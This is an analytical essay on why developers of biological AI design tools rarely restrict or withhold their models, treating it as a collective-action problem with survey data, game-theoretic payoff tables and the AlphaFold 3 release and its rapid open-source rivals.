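# Voluntary restraint among developers of biological AI models as a collective-action problem

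## Who builds biological AI models, and what do some of them hold back?

Biological AI models are machine-learning systems that work with the sequences of proteins, DNA and whole genomes. University groups, research institutes and companies in dozens of countries build them, mostly for medicine and basic research. A small number of these developers limit what their models can do or who may use them, because they fear that someone could use a model to make a pathogen or a toxin. A limit counts as voluntary restraint here when no law requires it and the developer gives something up by setting it.

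A laboratory that withholds a biological AI model gives something up, but this may improve safety very little if another laboratory publishes a model that does the same job. Economists call a situation a collective-action problem when a group would be better off if all its members did something, but each member individually has a reason not to. How well biological AI fits that description depends on who the developers are, how many there are, and what they lose by holding models back.

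### What the models do

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that scientists use to predict how biological molecules or genomes behave, or to design new ones. Proteins are the easiest example. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds, so a biologist can write it as a string in a twenty-letter alphabet. The order of the letters largely determines how the chain folds, and the fold largely determines what the protein does. To train a protein language model, developers hide letters in millions of natural sequences and adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the missing letters well. A model that has learned which letters tend to occur together can also generate sequences that do not exist in nature.

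One harmless product of this is a new glowing protein. Biologists attach green fluorescent proteins to other molecules to see where in a cell those molecules go. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the model ESM3 generated a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one, a difference that would correspond to hundreds of millions of years of natural evolution. Changing that much of the sequence at random would almost never produce a working protein, because most changes of that size leave a chain that does not fold into anything useful.

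A chatbot takes questions and returns answers in ordinary language, whereas a design tool takes a sequence, or a shape that the new protein has to fit, and returns sequences or scores. The usual safeguards on chatbots depend on language, because the developer either trains the model to refuse certain requests or runs a filter over the conversation. A string of amino acids contains no statement of purpose to refuse. Zakaria (2026) makes roughly this point in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describing existing governance frameworks as built around content filters and refusals, which fit design tools badly.

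The two kinds of system also seem to pose different risks. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the source of later writers' definition of design tools, treats these tools as a separate class of risk from language models. The usual worry about chatbots is that they help people with little training. According to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, some biological tools could instead advance the science and make possible deadlier attacks than anyone can carry out now. Sandbrink allowed that design tools might one day lower the skill barrier too, if their designs came to work without laboratory testing. The distinction between the two classes is also becoming less clear. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, a general-purpose language model, has designed protein binders on its own that later passed experimental tests. The Frontier Model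 Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, is entirely about combining AI agents with these tools.

### Why the same abilities cure and harm

In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) identified two properties of biological AI models that underlie the fear of misuse. Accurate prediction reduces the number of experiments a project needs, whatever its purpose. The ability to design new molecules could also increase the maximum possible harm, because a designed agent might be worse than anything found in nature. They expected the danger to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups, such as state weapons programmes, because making and delivering a biological agent involves difficulties that software does not solve.

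Medical researchers want both properties from the models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chan and colleagues write, researchers used protein language models to predict which variants of the virus would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A vaccine maker needs that prediction to choose next year's vaccine, but someone who wanted a virus to get past the vaccine would want it too. No setting inside the model separates the two uses, so a developer cannot remove only the dangerous one. This is also why RAND's August 2026 proposals, as described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), would put protections around tools and datasets behind some of the most exciting medical advances.

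Researchers disagree about how dangerous biological AI models are today. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) describes two positions. Peppin and colleagues argued in 2025 that current biological tools, though highly capable, are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, while Brent and McKelvey, among others, think it highly likely that AI tools will significantly help people who want biological weapons. Researchers have used genomic models to write complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of these worked in the laboratory. But according to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown an AI system designing a novel human pathogen that experiments then confirmed. They also stress that a novel sequence is a long way from a dangerous organism. A developer who holds something back is therefore mostly accepting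 a loss now to prevent a harm that has not happened and may not happen, which is harder to justify to a funder or a shareholder than fixing a known defect.

### Four ways of holding back, and their price

In data exclusion, the developer leaves certain data out of the training set, typically the genomes of viruses that infect humans, so that the finished model performs poorly on them. Evo 2, a genomic model from the Arc Institute, and the open version of ESM3 were both trained this way. The weaker performance affects virologists and vaccine researchers, who have the best reasons for wanting a model that works well on viruses. A rival model trained on all the data will outperform the filtered one on those tasks, and papers that compare models will show the difference.

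Managed access limits who can use a model without changing what the model can do. The developer gives the model only to vetted users, or keeps it on its own computers and lets outsiders send queries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target, as an example of a tool open only to selected researchers. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes managed access as a range of arrangements between fully open and fully closed. At the fully open end, developers release open weights, meaning they publish the model's learned parameters for anyone to download and cannot withdraw them afterwards.

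A developer that keeps its model's weights private but lets others query the model has to vet users and pay for servers, which is an inconvenience for a company and may be beyond a laboratory of six people. The developer also loses standing, because other scientists cannot examine the model's internals, adapt it, or build their own models on it, and each of those uses would have brought a citation. For a company, the benefits can still outweigh these losses, since a firm that sells queries earns more by keeping the weights to itself. Offering a model only as a paid service is therefore poor evidence of restraint unless the owner also turns away paying customers.

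Non-release is simpler. The developer trains a model, perhaps publishes a paper about it, and gives the model to nobody. It can still use the model in-house, but it forgoes nearly all the benefits of release, including outside users who find errors, and reviewers may doubt results they cannot reproduce. A pharmaceutical company may have built its model only for in-house use, in which case it loses nothing by keeping the model secret, and the secrecy has little to do with biosecurity.

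Testing before release can mean a risk assessment, in which the developer and often outside biosecurity experts work through how someone might misuse the model, or an evaluation, in which the developer checks whether the model can perform a worrying task. Both cost money and delay release, in a field where the second group to publish gets much less credit than the first. The expertise is also scarce outside a few institutions. Testing counts as restraint only to the extent that the developer is prepared to act on a bad result, which outsiders can't easily judge from the published test alone.

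These disadvantages of restraint follow from academic and commercial incentives, and their sizes are guesswork. There is now fairly good evidence about how often developers accept them.

### Counting the models

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by David Atanasov, Niccolò Zanichelli and Jean-Stanislas Denain of the research organisation Epoch AI, provides the broadest evidence. Released in February 2026 and commissioned by the funder Sentinel Bio, it presents a database of 1,196 models, nearly all from September 2024 or later. The team searched three academic indexes and found roughly 34,000 candidate papers. One language model screened the titles and abstracts, a second screening pass covered the full texts, and another language model extracted facts about each AI system from the remaining papers. Human annotators reviewed the 72 most notable models and checked every entry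 for which the software had reported a safeguard.

Universities produced the vast majority of the models, followed by research institutes and corporations. Among the 72 notable models, the order reverses and corporations lead. The United States and China together account for most of the models, and about 29% of those with known origins involved organisations from more than one country. But Epoch could establish the origins of only about 72% of the models, and it has little information about what biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use.

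| What the developers documented | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any safeguard, all 1,196 models | 3.2% |
| Any safeguard, frontier language models only | 95% |
| Any safeguard, all other models | 1.4% |
| A risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| A risk-related evaluation before release | 2.3% |
| Published code for running the model | 58% |
| Published training data | 46% |
| Published weights | 23% |
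| Access only through a programming interface (API) | 3.8% |

The second and third rows explain the first. Epoch included the large general-purpose language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because biologists use them too, and nearly all of these have safeguards. Take them out and 1.4% of the rest remain, which by arithmetic is about 17 models. Some 35% of those filter their training data, so the known practitioners of data exclusion in this whole body of work come to about six models. Techniques applied after training are more common, at 65%, or about eleven models. (A model can have more than one safeguard.)

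The 1.4% figure isn't a sound measure of negligence, though I think most readers take it as one at first.

Nearly half the database consists of tools for protein engineering and for designing small drug-like molecules. A great many of these have no plausible use in an attack, so their developers had nothing to hold back. The count also depends on what developers reported. Epoch required a concrete action, so a paper that only acknowledged a risk, or asserted that the benefits outweighed it, counted as having no safeguard. That rule is sensible, but it means Epoch would classify a group that dropped a dataset without mentioning it the same way as a group that never considered the risk. A search of papers would also miss the fullest form of restraint, which is never announcing a model at all.

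The figures count the safeguards that exist, but Epoch did not assess how well they work. It warns that anyone with the weights of an open model can remove some safeguards.

The 23% figure for open weights probably makes the field look more closed than it is, because a competent outsider can often retrain a model whose code and data are published, and can do so cheaply if the model is small. Published weights are also widely reused. About one in five models in the database (253 of 1,196) is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, meaning that its developers trained a finished model further on a narrower task. Of these, 58 are built on a single family of protein language models, so the developers of a base model make many decisions that affect others who build on it.

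### Which models matter

To judge how much restraint is missing, it helps to know which models are dangerous. The best attempt to identify them is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which Toby Webster, Richard Moulange and colleagues at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. They gathered 1,131 tools from 76 countries (Chan and colleagues give 1,107) and picked 57 leading ones, from 24 countries, for close study. They scored each on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were rated Red, for high concern, and 15 Amber, for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29, about half, called for no immediate action.

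Of the 13 Red tools, 8 (61.5%) were fully open source. Policy writing often cites this figure, but it partly reflects how the index works, because availability counted towards the score and made open tools more likely to be rated Red. A more telling result, which Chan and colleagues also cite, is that misuse-relevant capability and accessibility showed no correlation across the tools. If developers were holding back the dangerous models, the more capable tools should be less accessible. With 57 tools, a weak tendency could easily go unnoticed, but a strong tendency to restrict the more dangerous models would probably have shown up.

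Neither survey lets outsiders check the individual cases, because both groups practise managed access on their own data. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name its 57 tools. Epoch removed the safeguard information from its public download and gives it only on request to people with a legitimate interest.

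### Why there are so many possible developers

Only a handful of companies build frontier language models because training one is very expensive. Most biological models are much smaller. Moulange and colleagues put the cost of training a popular protein-folding model with 130 million parameters at about $10,000 in 2023 prices. The training took four weeks on eight graphics processors. Most models in Epoch's database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and Evo 2, among the largest, has 40 billion. The most expensive training runs cost in the high millions of dollars, but even these use about a hundredth of the computation used to train a frontier language model.

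Money keeps few people out at the lower end, and Epoch's team thinks progress depends more on the supply and quality of data than on computing power. Much of that data is in public archives that biologists have filled for decades. Skill is also becoming less of a barrier. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports that AI coding agents have matured and made computational biology easier to enter. A university group with a modest grant still can't repeat the largest runs, and corporations lead among the notable models. But for a tool of ordinary size, dozens of groups or more could probably build a comparable model, meaning one that would serve a given misuse about as well. Those groups would be under many different governments, with no common employer, funder or regulator.

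### The economics in plain words

The economic concept of an externality helps describe these developers' position. An externality is an effect of someone's decision that falls on other people and that the decider neither pays for nor gets paid for. Factory smoke is the usual example. If a released model made a pandemic slightly more likely, nearly all of the expected harm would fall on people other than its developers.

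As a hypothetical example, suppose a laboratory of twenty people would lose $100,000 worth of grants and recognition by holding a model back, and that they care only about themselves. They are about one four-hundred-millionth of humanity, so if the harm would fall evenly on everyone, withholding the model is in their interest only if it prevents an expected loss to the world of more than $40 trillion. It is in the world's interest once the prevented loss exceeds $100,000 plus whatever other scientists lose by not having the model. Real scientists have consciences and reputations, which narrow this gap, but conscience would still have to make up a very large difference.

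The last part of that sum, the loss to other scientists, is also an externality, but it counts in favor of openness. An open model helps people who never pay its makers, so it is close to a public good, which is a benefit that nobody can be shut out of and that one person's use does not diminish. Safety from engineered pandemics is a public good too. People tend to contribute too little to such goods because they benefit whether they contribute or not. Developers of biological models have to weigh two public goods, open science and safety, and academia rewards the first with citations and jobs while offering hardly anything for the second. Openness is still the better contribution when a model has no serious potential for misuse.

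In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own choice, but everyone may still dislike the result. Drivers in a traffic jam may each have picked the best route available given where the others are, yet all of them would get home sooner if half had taken the train. The low rate of safeguards in Epoch's database could be an equilibrium of this kind, in which developers would all prefer a more careful field but each has good reason not to go first. The rate could also be low because most developers have examined their own models and seen no danger, or have never looked. The survey figures are compatible with all three explanations, which call for different remedies.

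## What kind of game are the developers in?

If developers release their models without limits because each has good reason not to be the first to limit its own, that reason should show up in what each developer gains and loses under every combination of choices. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, these gains and losses are called payoffs. Even two developers with two choices each can face four different situations, depending on their payoffs, and a remedy that works in one may fail or even do harm in another.

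### One example, four games

Suppose that developers A and B have trained comparable models, and each must decide whether to restrict its model or release it openly without knowing what the other will do. If both restrict, each gets a payoff of 0. If only one releases, it gets all the users and citations and gains 3, while the other loses 1 because reviewers compare its work with a model anyone can download. If both release, they share the users and citations, and each gains 1.

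Harm is subtracted from these figures. Once an unrestricted model exists, somebody may misuse it, and a developer bears part of the expected harm through liability, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. This part, h, also falls on the restrained developer, since a disaster would hurt everyone who builds such models. A second release may make things worse, and e is the additional harm that each developer then bears. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

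| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 0, 0 | −1 − h, 3 − h |
| A releases | 3 − h, −1 − h | 1 − h − e, 1 − h − e |

If B restricts, A gets 0 by restricting and 3 − h by releasing, so it should restrict when h is above 3. If B releases, A gets −1 − h by restricting and 1 − h − e by releasing. The h appears in both payoffs and cancels, so A does better by restricting only when e is above 2. Once B's model is out, A's only reason to hold back is the harm its own release would add, however large the harm from B's model.

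| h | e | Game | A's best choice if B restricts | A's best choice if B releases | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 3 | below 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | release | release | both release |
| above 3 | below 2 | Assurance game | restrict | release | both restrict, or both release |
| below 3 | above 2 | Chicken | release | restrict | one releases, the other restricts |
| above 3 | above 2 | No dilemma | restrict | restrict | both restrict |

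The figures 3, 1 and −1 are arbitrary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the same warning about its own payoff tables, in which only the order of the outcomes matters.

### When releasing always pays

With h = 2 and e = 0, A's payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

| A's choice | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | −3 |
| Release | 1 | −1 |

Releasing is better for A in both columns. B reasons the same way, so both release and each gets −1, when each would have gotten 0 if both had held back. A promise from B to hold back doesn't change this, because A does best by releasing whether or not it believes B.

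The table of four games leaves out one condition of a prisoner's dilemma, which is that both players must prefer joint restraint to joint release. Here that requires h + e to be above 1. Below that, the developers are in a game called Deadlock, in which both release and both prefer that to joint restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes an example. In each round of its race, two players earn 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. But unsafe choices also build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of survival. Since 59 is about 87% of 68, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the risk passes about 13%.

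Deadlock probably describes most of biological AI, and this is mostly fine because most of the tools are harmless. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) similarly recommends that officials evaluate only narrow classes of model, to avoid hampering academic research that poses little risk. But two developers of a dangerous model can also be in Deadlock. A small laboratory bears almost none of the harm itself, so its h is close to zero unless conscience or legal liability raises it. Two such laboratories have no collective-action problem with each other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the same distinction, saying that damage to the public becomes a collective-action problem for the producers only if they also dislike the result. Laboratories in Deadlock would not sign an agreement to hold back, so somebody outside would have to change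 their payoffs.

### When each waits for the other

Raise h to 4, keep e at 0, and the developers are in an assurance game.

| A's choice | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | −5 |
| Release | −1 | −3 |

A now wants to match B's choice, so its decision depends on what it expects B to do. Let p be the probability that B restricts. Restricting gives A an expected payoff of −5(1 − p) and releasing gives it −p − 3(1 − p), so restricting is better only when p is above two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of restricting will therefore release, although it would have preferred that nobody released anything. The general threshold is (2 − e)/(h − 1 − e), which falls to two fifths if h rises to 6. Unlike the type of game, the threshold depends on the exact figures. But no value of h reduces it to zero while e stays below 2, so A always needs some trust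 that B will restrict.

Writers on general-purpose AI disagree about which of these games describes a race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, because the race is so dangerous to both sides. In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate, and either game can arise depending on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. At moderate risk, racing and mutual slowing are both equilibria, and at high risk, mutual slowing is the only one.

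Moving from low to middling risk in that model is much like raising h past 3. The example above has no counterpart to the high-risk result as long as e is small, because A and B choose only once and A can't respond to what B does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can pause or resume at any time, so a firm that pauses can benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. A disaster also ends all their profits for good, whereas a biology laboratory might never suffer for a misuse of its model, because investigators might never trace the attack back to the software. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* sets out the sceptics' view that laboratory work and expertise remain a barrier whatever a model can do. If they're right, h is small for every biological model. The argument that danger turns a race into an assurance game is therefore weaker for biological tools than for superintelligence.

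### When caution emboldens the rival

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The developers are in this kind of game if h = 2 and e = 3. A developer that releases alone then gets 1, one that restricts alone gets −3, and if both release they get −4 each. Developer A will restrict only if it thinks B is less than 50% likely to restrict. Askell and colleagues point out that in games of this kind, more trust weakens the incentive to cooperate. A laboratory's reputation for caution, or its public pledge to restrict, would make its rival more likely to release. Advice to build trust among developers, which is good in an assurance game, is therefore bad in this one.

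If h and e are both high, say 4 and 3, restraint is each developer's best choice whatever the rival does, so neither needs a promise from the other.

Liability doesn't fit h very well, because h is harm that both developers share, and a court would hardly fine B for damage done with A's model. A legal penalty falls only on a developer that released something, so it still counts against release when the rival has already released. In the prisoner's dilemma with h = 2 and e = 0, a penalty slightly above 2 on each release makes restraint best whatever the rival does. Adding 2 to h instead produces only the assurance game. An article in TIME attributes the safety commitments of frontier AI companies to both genuine concern and the risk of liability. Concern about the state of the world works like h and gives a developer no reason to hold back once the rival has released, but guilt at having caused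 harm oneself works like the fine.

### Weakest links, totals and best shots

The size of e relative to h depends on how the developers' efforts combine to produce safety. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined this question for public goods in general. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the possibilities with a city's defences. If the strength of a single wall depends on the total work of its builders, defence is a summation good. If the enemy comes over the lowest point of the wall, it is a weakest-link good. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it is a best-shot good.

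In Varian's model of the summation and best-shot cases, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. Nobody can free ride on a weakest-link good, because anyone who slackens lowers the level for all, including themselves. Each person will match the others' effort only as far as it is worthwhile for them, so the person with the least to gain relative to cost sets the limit. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tests the theory on human subjects and reports strong support for its predictions, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot.

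Safety from deliberate misuse looks like a weakest-link good. If nine developers hold back and a tenth publishes a comparable model, a misuser downloads the tenth developer's model. Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption in their model, where the risk depends only on the more capable of the two firms' systems. In the example, e = 0 because a second release gives the misuser nothing new. If harm added up, the second release would do as much damage as the first, and e would equal h. The two assumptions lead to different games as the danger rises.

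| h | Weakest link (e = 0) | Summation (e = h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 to 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| above 3 | Assurance game | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

Economists tend to regard weakest-link goods as the easier kind to provide voluntarily, but the table gives a less hopeful picture for developers. If harm adds up, enough danger makes restraint worthwhile for each developer on its own. In the weakest-link case, each developer still needs to trust the other, however dangerous the models become. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces the textbook version of the weakest-link game, in which contributing costs 1 and each player gets a benefit of 2 if both contribute. That is an assurance game from the start, whereas developers with h below 3 are not yet in one.

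Having more developers makes the problem worse, but only because developers differ. Varian shows that if everyone has the same costs and benefits, adding people to a weakest-link system doesn't change its reliability. If their costs vary, reliability falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care very expensive. Developers of biological tools range from rich companies to laboratories that depend on each new grant.

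The pure weakest-link case is an extreme, however. Models differ in quality and in the skill they require, so if the best developer holds back, a misuser may have to use a model that is worse or harder to run. Restraint above the minimum then still has some value. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls these intermediate goods weaker-link goods and finds that they have a single equilibrium, whereas pure weakest-link goods have a range of equilibria. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) is more encouraging about weaker-link goods and shows that self-enforcing arrangements can leave every party better off than in any equilibrium without such arrangements.

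How closely biology fits the weakest-link case is likely to change. The Frontier Model Forum expects the combination of AI agents and biological tools to make misuse more accessible. An agent that can operate an awkward tool for the user removes ease of use as a difference between models, so safety depends more on the least careful developer. By contrast, the risk of accidents grows with the total amount of activity, so every developer's care reduces it a little whatever the others do. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* expects AI to increase the volume and speed of biological work, and with it the opportunities for accidents.

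Brooks has a more basic objection to the weakest-link idea. Hirshleifer illustrated it with a low island where each resident builds a stretch of sea dyke and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. Brooks replies that a resident can build a dyke around his own plot. On a square island shared by two people, this costs half as much again because he must build three sides instead of two, but it works even if his neighbour builds nothing. Biosecurity also has protections of this kind. Chan and colleagues describe model safeguards as layers of a defence in which no single layer is sufficient, and they list pathogen surveillance among the priorities outside the models. The least careful developer sets the level of one layer, and the other layers can still provide protection.

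### Companies, laboratories and institutes

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something in the example:

- High trust is a high p.
- Shared upside is the value of both restricting.
- Low exposure means losing little by restricting alone.
- Low advantage means gaining little by releasing alone.
- Shared downside is how bad it is for both if both release.

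They had AI companies in mind and mostly assumed that these companies care only about profit, an assumption they consider false but useful as a worst case. University laboratories and non-profit institutes compete for things other than profit, and their payoffs must be inferred from how they earn money and recognition.

The advantage of releasing alone is probably largest for university laboratories, where most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. Companies may gain less from being first than people assume because, as Askell and colleagues concede, a late entrant can build on the leader's research and learn from the market it opened. A non-profit institute wants influence, which it can gain effectively by releasing an open model that everyone uses, so its advantage is closer to a university's than to a company's.

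How exposed a developer is when it holds back alone depends on who bears the loss. A company can spread the loss from one failed model over several products. In a university, the loss may fall on a doctoral student with one model to show for four years of work, and a supervisor who asks for restraint is asking that student to bear it. An institute with a patient donor can hold back even if no one else does, but one that relies on short grants is about as exposed as a university group.

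Companies also gain the most from shared restraint, because they can all charge for access if nobody gives the models away. A university laboratory gains very little from it, apart from the absence of a scandal. How much an institute gains depends on its charter, since a founder who set it up to make science open will count every restricted model as a failure.

The shared downside is greatest for developers with something to lose. Companies have investors, customers and assets a court can seize. But Askell and colleagues note that a company can't lose more than it owns and may therefore give too little weight to the worst disasters. University groups would suffer mainly from guilt or from funders turning against the whole field. An institute that raises money on a promise of public benefit might not survive if the public blamed its model for a disaster.

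Trust is easiest among a few developers who know one another, such as the frontier AI companies and the larger institutes. University groups publish nearly everything, so their rivals would soon learn of a release, but too late to do anything about it. Biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies that build models for their own use are the hardest to trust. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are less able to sustain a mutual slowdown when they can hide their progress, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

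This puts university laboratories, which produce the vast majority of the models, nearest to the prisoner's dilemma or to Deadlock. A securely funded institute is the best candidate for the assurance game. When an institute of this kind faces a university laboratory, the result can be worse than either payoff table suggests. Suppose A is an institute with h = 4, B is a university laboratory with h = 2, and e is 0 for both. B releases regardless of what A does. A would restrict if B did, but it expects B to release, so it releases too. A ends with a payoff of −3 and B with −1.

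Askell and colleagues mention bargaining as a possible solution when cooperation creates more total value. If A pays B 2 on condition that B restricts, B gets 2 instead of the 1 it could get by releasing alone, and A gets −2 instead of −3. Any payment between 1 and 3 would leave both better off. In practice, the payment might be a conditional research grant.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence. The model produces versions of the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, as well as another lopsided case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader pauses because it is likely to win even at a slower pace and fears catastrophe more than losing. The laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Similarly, a leading institute could restrict its biological model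 while a trailing laboratory makes a worse one public.

### What two players leave out

Real developers seldom choose at the same time. If A restricts first and B can see it, B in the assurance game gets 0 for restricting and −1 for releasing, so B restricts too. Varian proves a corresponding result for weakest-link goods, where taking turns selects the best equilibrium. This is a reason to announce restraint early, though doing so has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where B releases anyway. The argument also assumes that A's choice is final. Nobody can take back published weights, but A can lift a restriction at any time, so B may reasonably wonder how long A's restraint will last.

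There are also many more than two developers, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which affects whether restraint spreads. Askell and colleagues think models of one-off games make cooperation look less likely than it is, because repeated dealings let developers build trust and retaliate against those who break it.

Modeling the situation as a game between two developers also simplifies it in other ways. Restraint comes in degrees, and a developer that excludes some data while its rival vets users may not be able to tell whether the rival is doing its share. The payoffs also leave out everyone else, including the patients and scientists who would benefit from an open model and the public that would suffer from a misused one, so the outcome the two developers like best may not be the best for the world.

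In the example, both developers have the same correct estimate of the harm. Real developers disagree about it, and one who sincerely thinks a model is safe will release it without any selfish motive. Others may never have estimated the harm at all. Askell and colleagues note that a company can defect unintentionally because it fails to foresee the consequences of investing very little in safety. Few developers in Epoch AI's survey documented a risk assessment, so many may have released their models without weighing any payoffs.

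## What happened when developers held something back?

In the two-developer example, if only one laboratory restricts its model, it loses users to the other. Since 2024, several developers have held something back, which provides some evidence of how much a laboratory loses and how soon a rival appears. AlphaFold 3 is the best documented of these cases but has the least to do with safety, because its owners restricted it largely to protect a business. It is good evidence of how fast rivals replace a withheld model, but it doesn't show much about whether they would respect a limit set for biosecurity.

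### AlphaFold 3 and its copies

Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024. AlphaFold 2, from 2020, predicted the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind had made it open source. The new model also predicted how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Small molecules matter a great deal to drug designers because many drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein. Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024) claimed that the model was at least 50% better than existing methods at predicting how proteins interact with other types of molecule.

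Outside scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a free web server and only for non-commercial work. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), the server allowed ten predictions a day and did not allow predictions of proteins together with potential drugs. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic’s ability to pursue commercial drug discovery".

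Biosecurity may have played some part too. DeepMind consulted more than fifty experts, some of them in biosecurity, about the capabilities and risks of successive AlphaFold models. But Isomorphic Labs did not tie any particular limit to the experts' advice, and the reason Kohli gave was about drugs.

Rivals responded within months. The table lists the releases in order. Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence are standard software licences that allow commercial use.

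| Date | Model | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs) | Web server, non-commercial use only |
| 30 August 2024 | HelixFold3 (Baidu) | Non-commercial release |
| 9 September 2024 | Chai-1 (Chai Discovery) | Free web service, companies included; weights non-commercial at first, later Apache 2.0 |
| 8 November 2024 | Protenix (ByteDance) | Code repository, non-commercial at first; Apache 2.0 by April 2025 |
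| 11 November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | Code and, on request, weights, non-commercial use only |
| November 2024 | Boltz-1 (MIT) | Code, weights and training data under the MIT licence |

Baidu's *Technical Report of HelixFold3 for Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (2024) came out 114 days after DeepMind's announcement. Baidu said its model was comparable to AlphaFold 3 on small molecules and nucleic acids but still behind on complexes of several proteins. Ten days later Chai Discovery, a start-up whose backers include OpenAI, released Chai-1, which it described as the result of a few months of intense work. *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) reports a 77% success rate on PoseBusters, a test of how well a program places small molecules against a protein, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The difference is too small to show that Chai-1 was better, but it suggests that AlphaFold 3 no longer had a lead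 on that task.

Boltz-1 was the first of these models that a company could download, alter and use however it liked. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* claims accuracy at the level of AlphaFold 3, but the team inferred this from a comparison with Chai-1, in which Boltz-1 did at least as well. The project's backers included the US Department of Energy, which helped with computing, and a US defence programme that looks for medical countermeasures to new threats, which contributed money. At least one security agency therefore helped pay for an open model, presumably because it saw the model as a defensive tool.

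ByteDance created the code repository for Protenix on 8 November 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, while *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) dates the release to January 2025. In February 2026 ByteDance released Protenix-v1, which it calls the first open-source model to outperform AlphaFold 3 under the same training-data cutoff, model size and computing budget. Protenix-v1 has 368 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier language model.

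How long AlphaFold 3's lead lasted therefore depends on what counts as catching up. Baidu matched some of the model's capabilities in under four months. After about six months, a company could download a model that was roughly as good, and a better open model took 21 months, if ByteDance's claim holds. Some researchers doubt that the earlier copies fully matched AlphaFold 3. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, slightly below it, and a researcher in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* thought that the reproductions before OpenFold3 were close but not exact. The early dates probably matter more for judging restraint, since few uses depend on small differences in benchmark scores.

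### Why the copies came so quickly

DeepMind withheld the weights of AlphaFold 3 but published the method in *Nature*, and most of the training data was in public databases, so rivals lacked only the trained model. The MIT group started from the same approach and then looked for improvements, according to MIT News in December 2024. To slow its rivals, a developer would have to withhold the method as well as the weights, but a paper without the method is worth much less to the scientists who write it.

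The restriction also seems to have sped up DeepMind's rivals. According to MIT News, AlphaFold 3's limits drew criticism from scientists and set off a global race to build a version that companies could use. In the payoff table of the two-developer example, the reward for releasing alone was fixed at 3. Here, DeepMind's decision increased that reward, because it left a whole industry wanting a tool that nobody was supplying. Before OpenFold3 was officially released, five pharmaceutical companies had already teamed up to train it on their private data, which neither a public server nor a non-commercial licence would have allowed.

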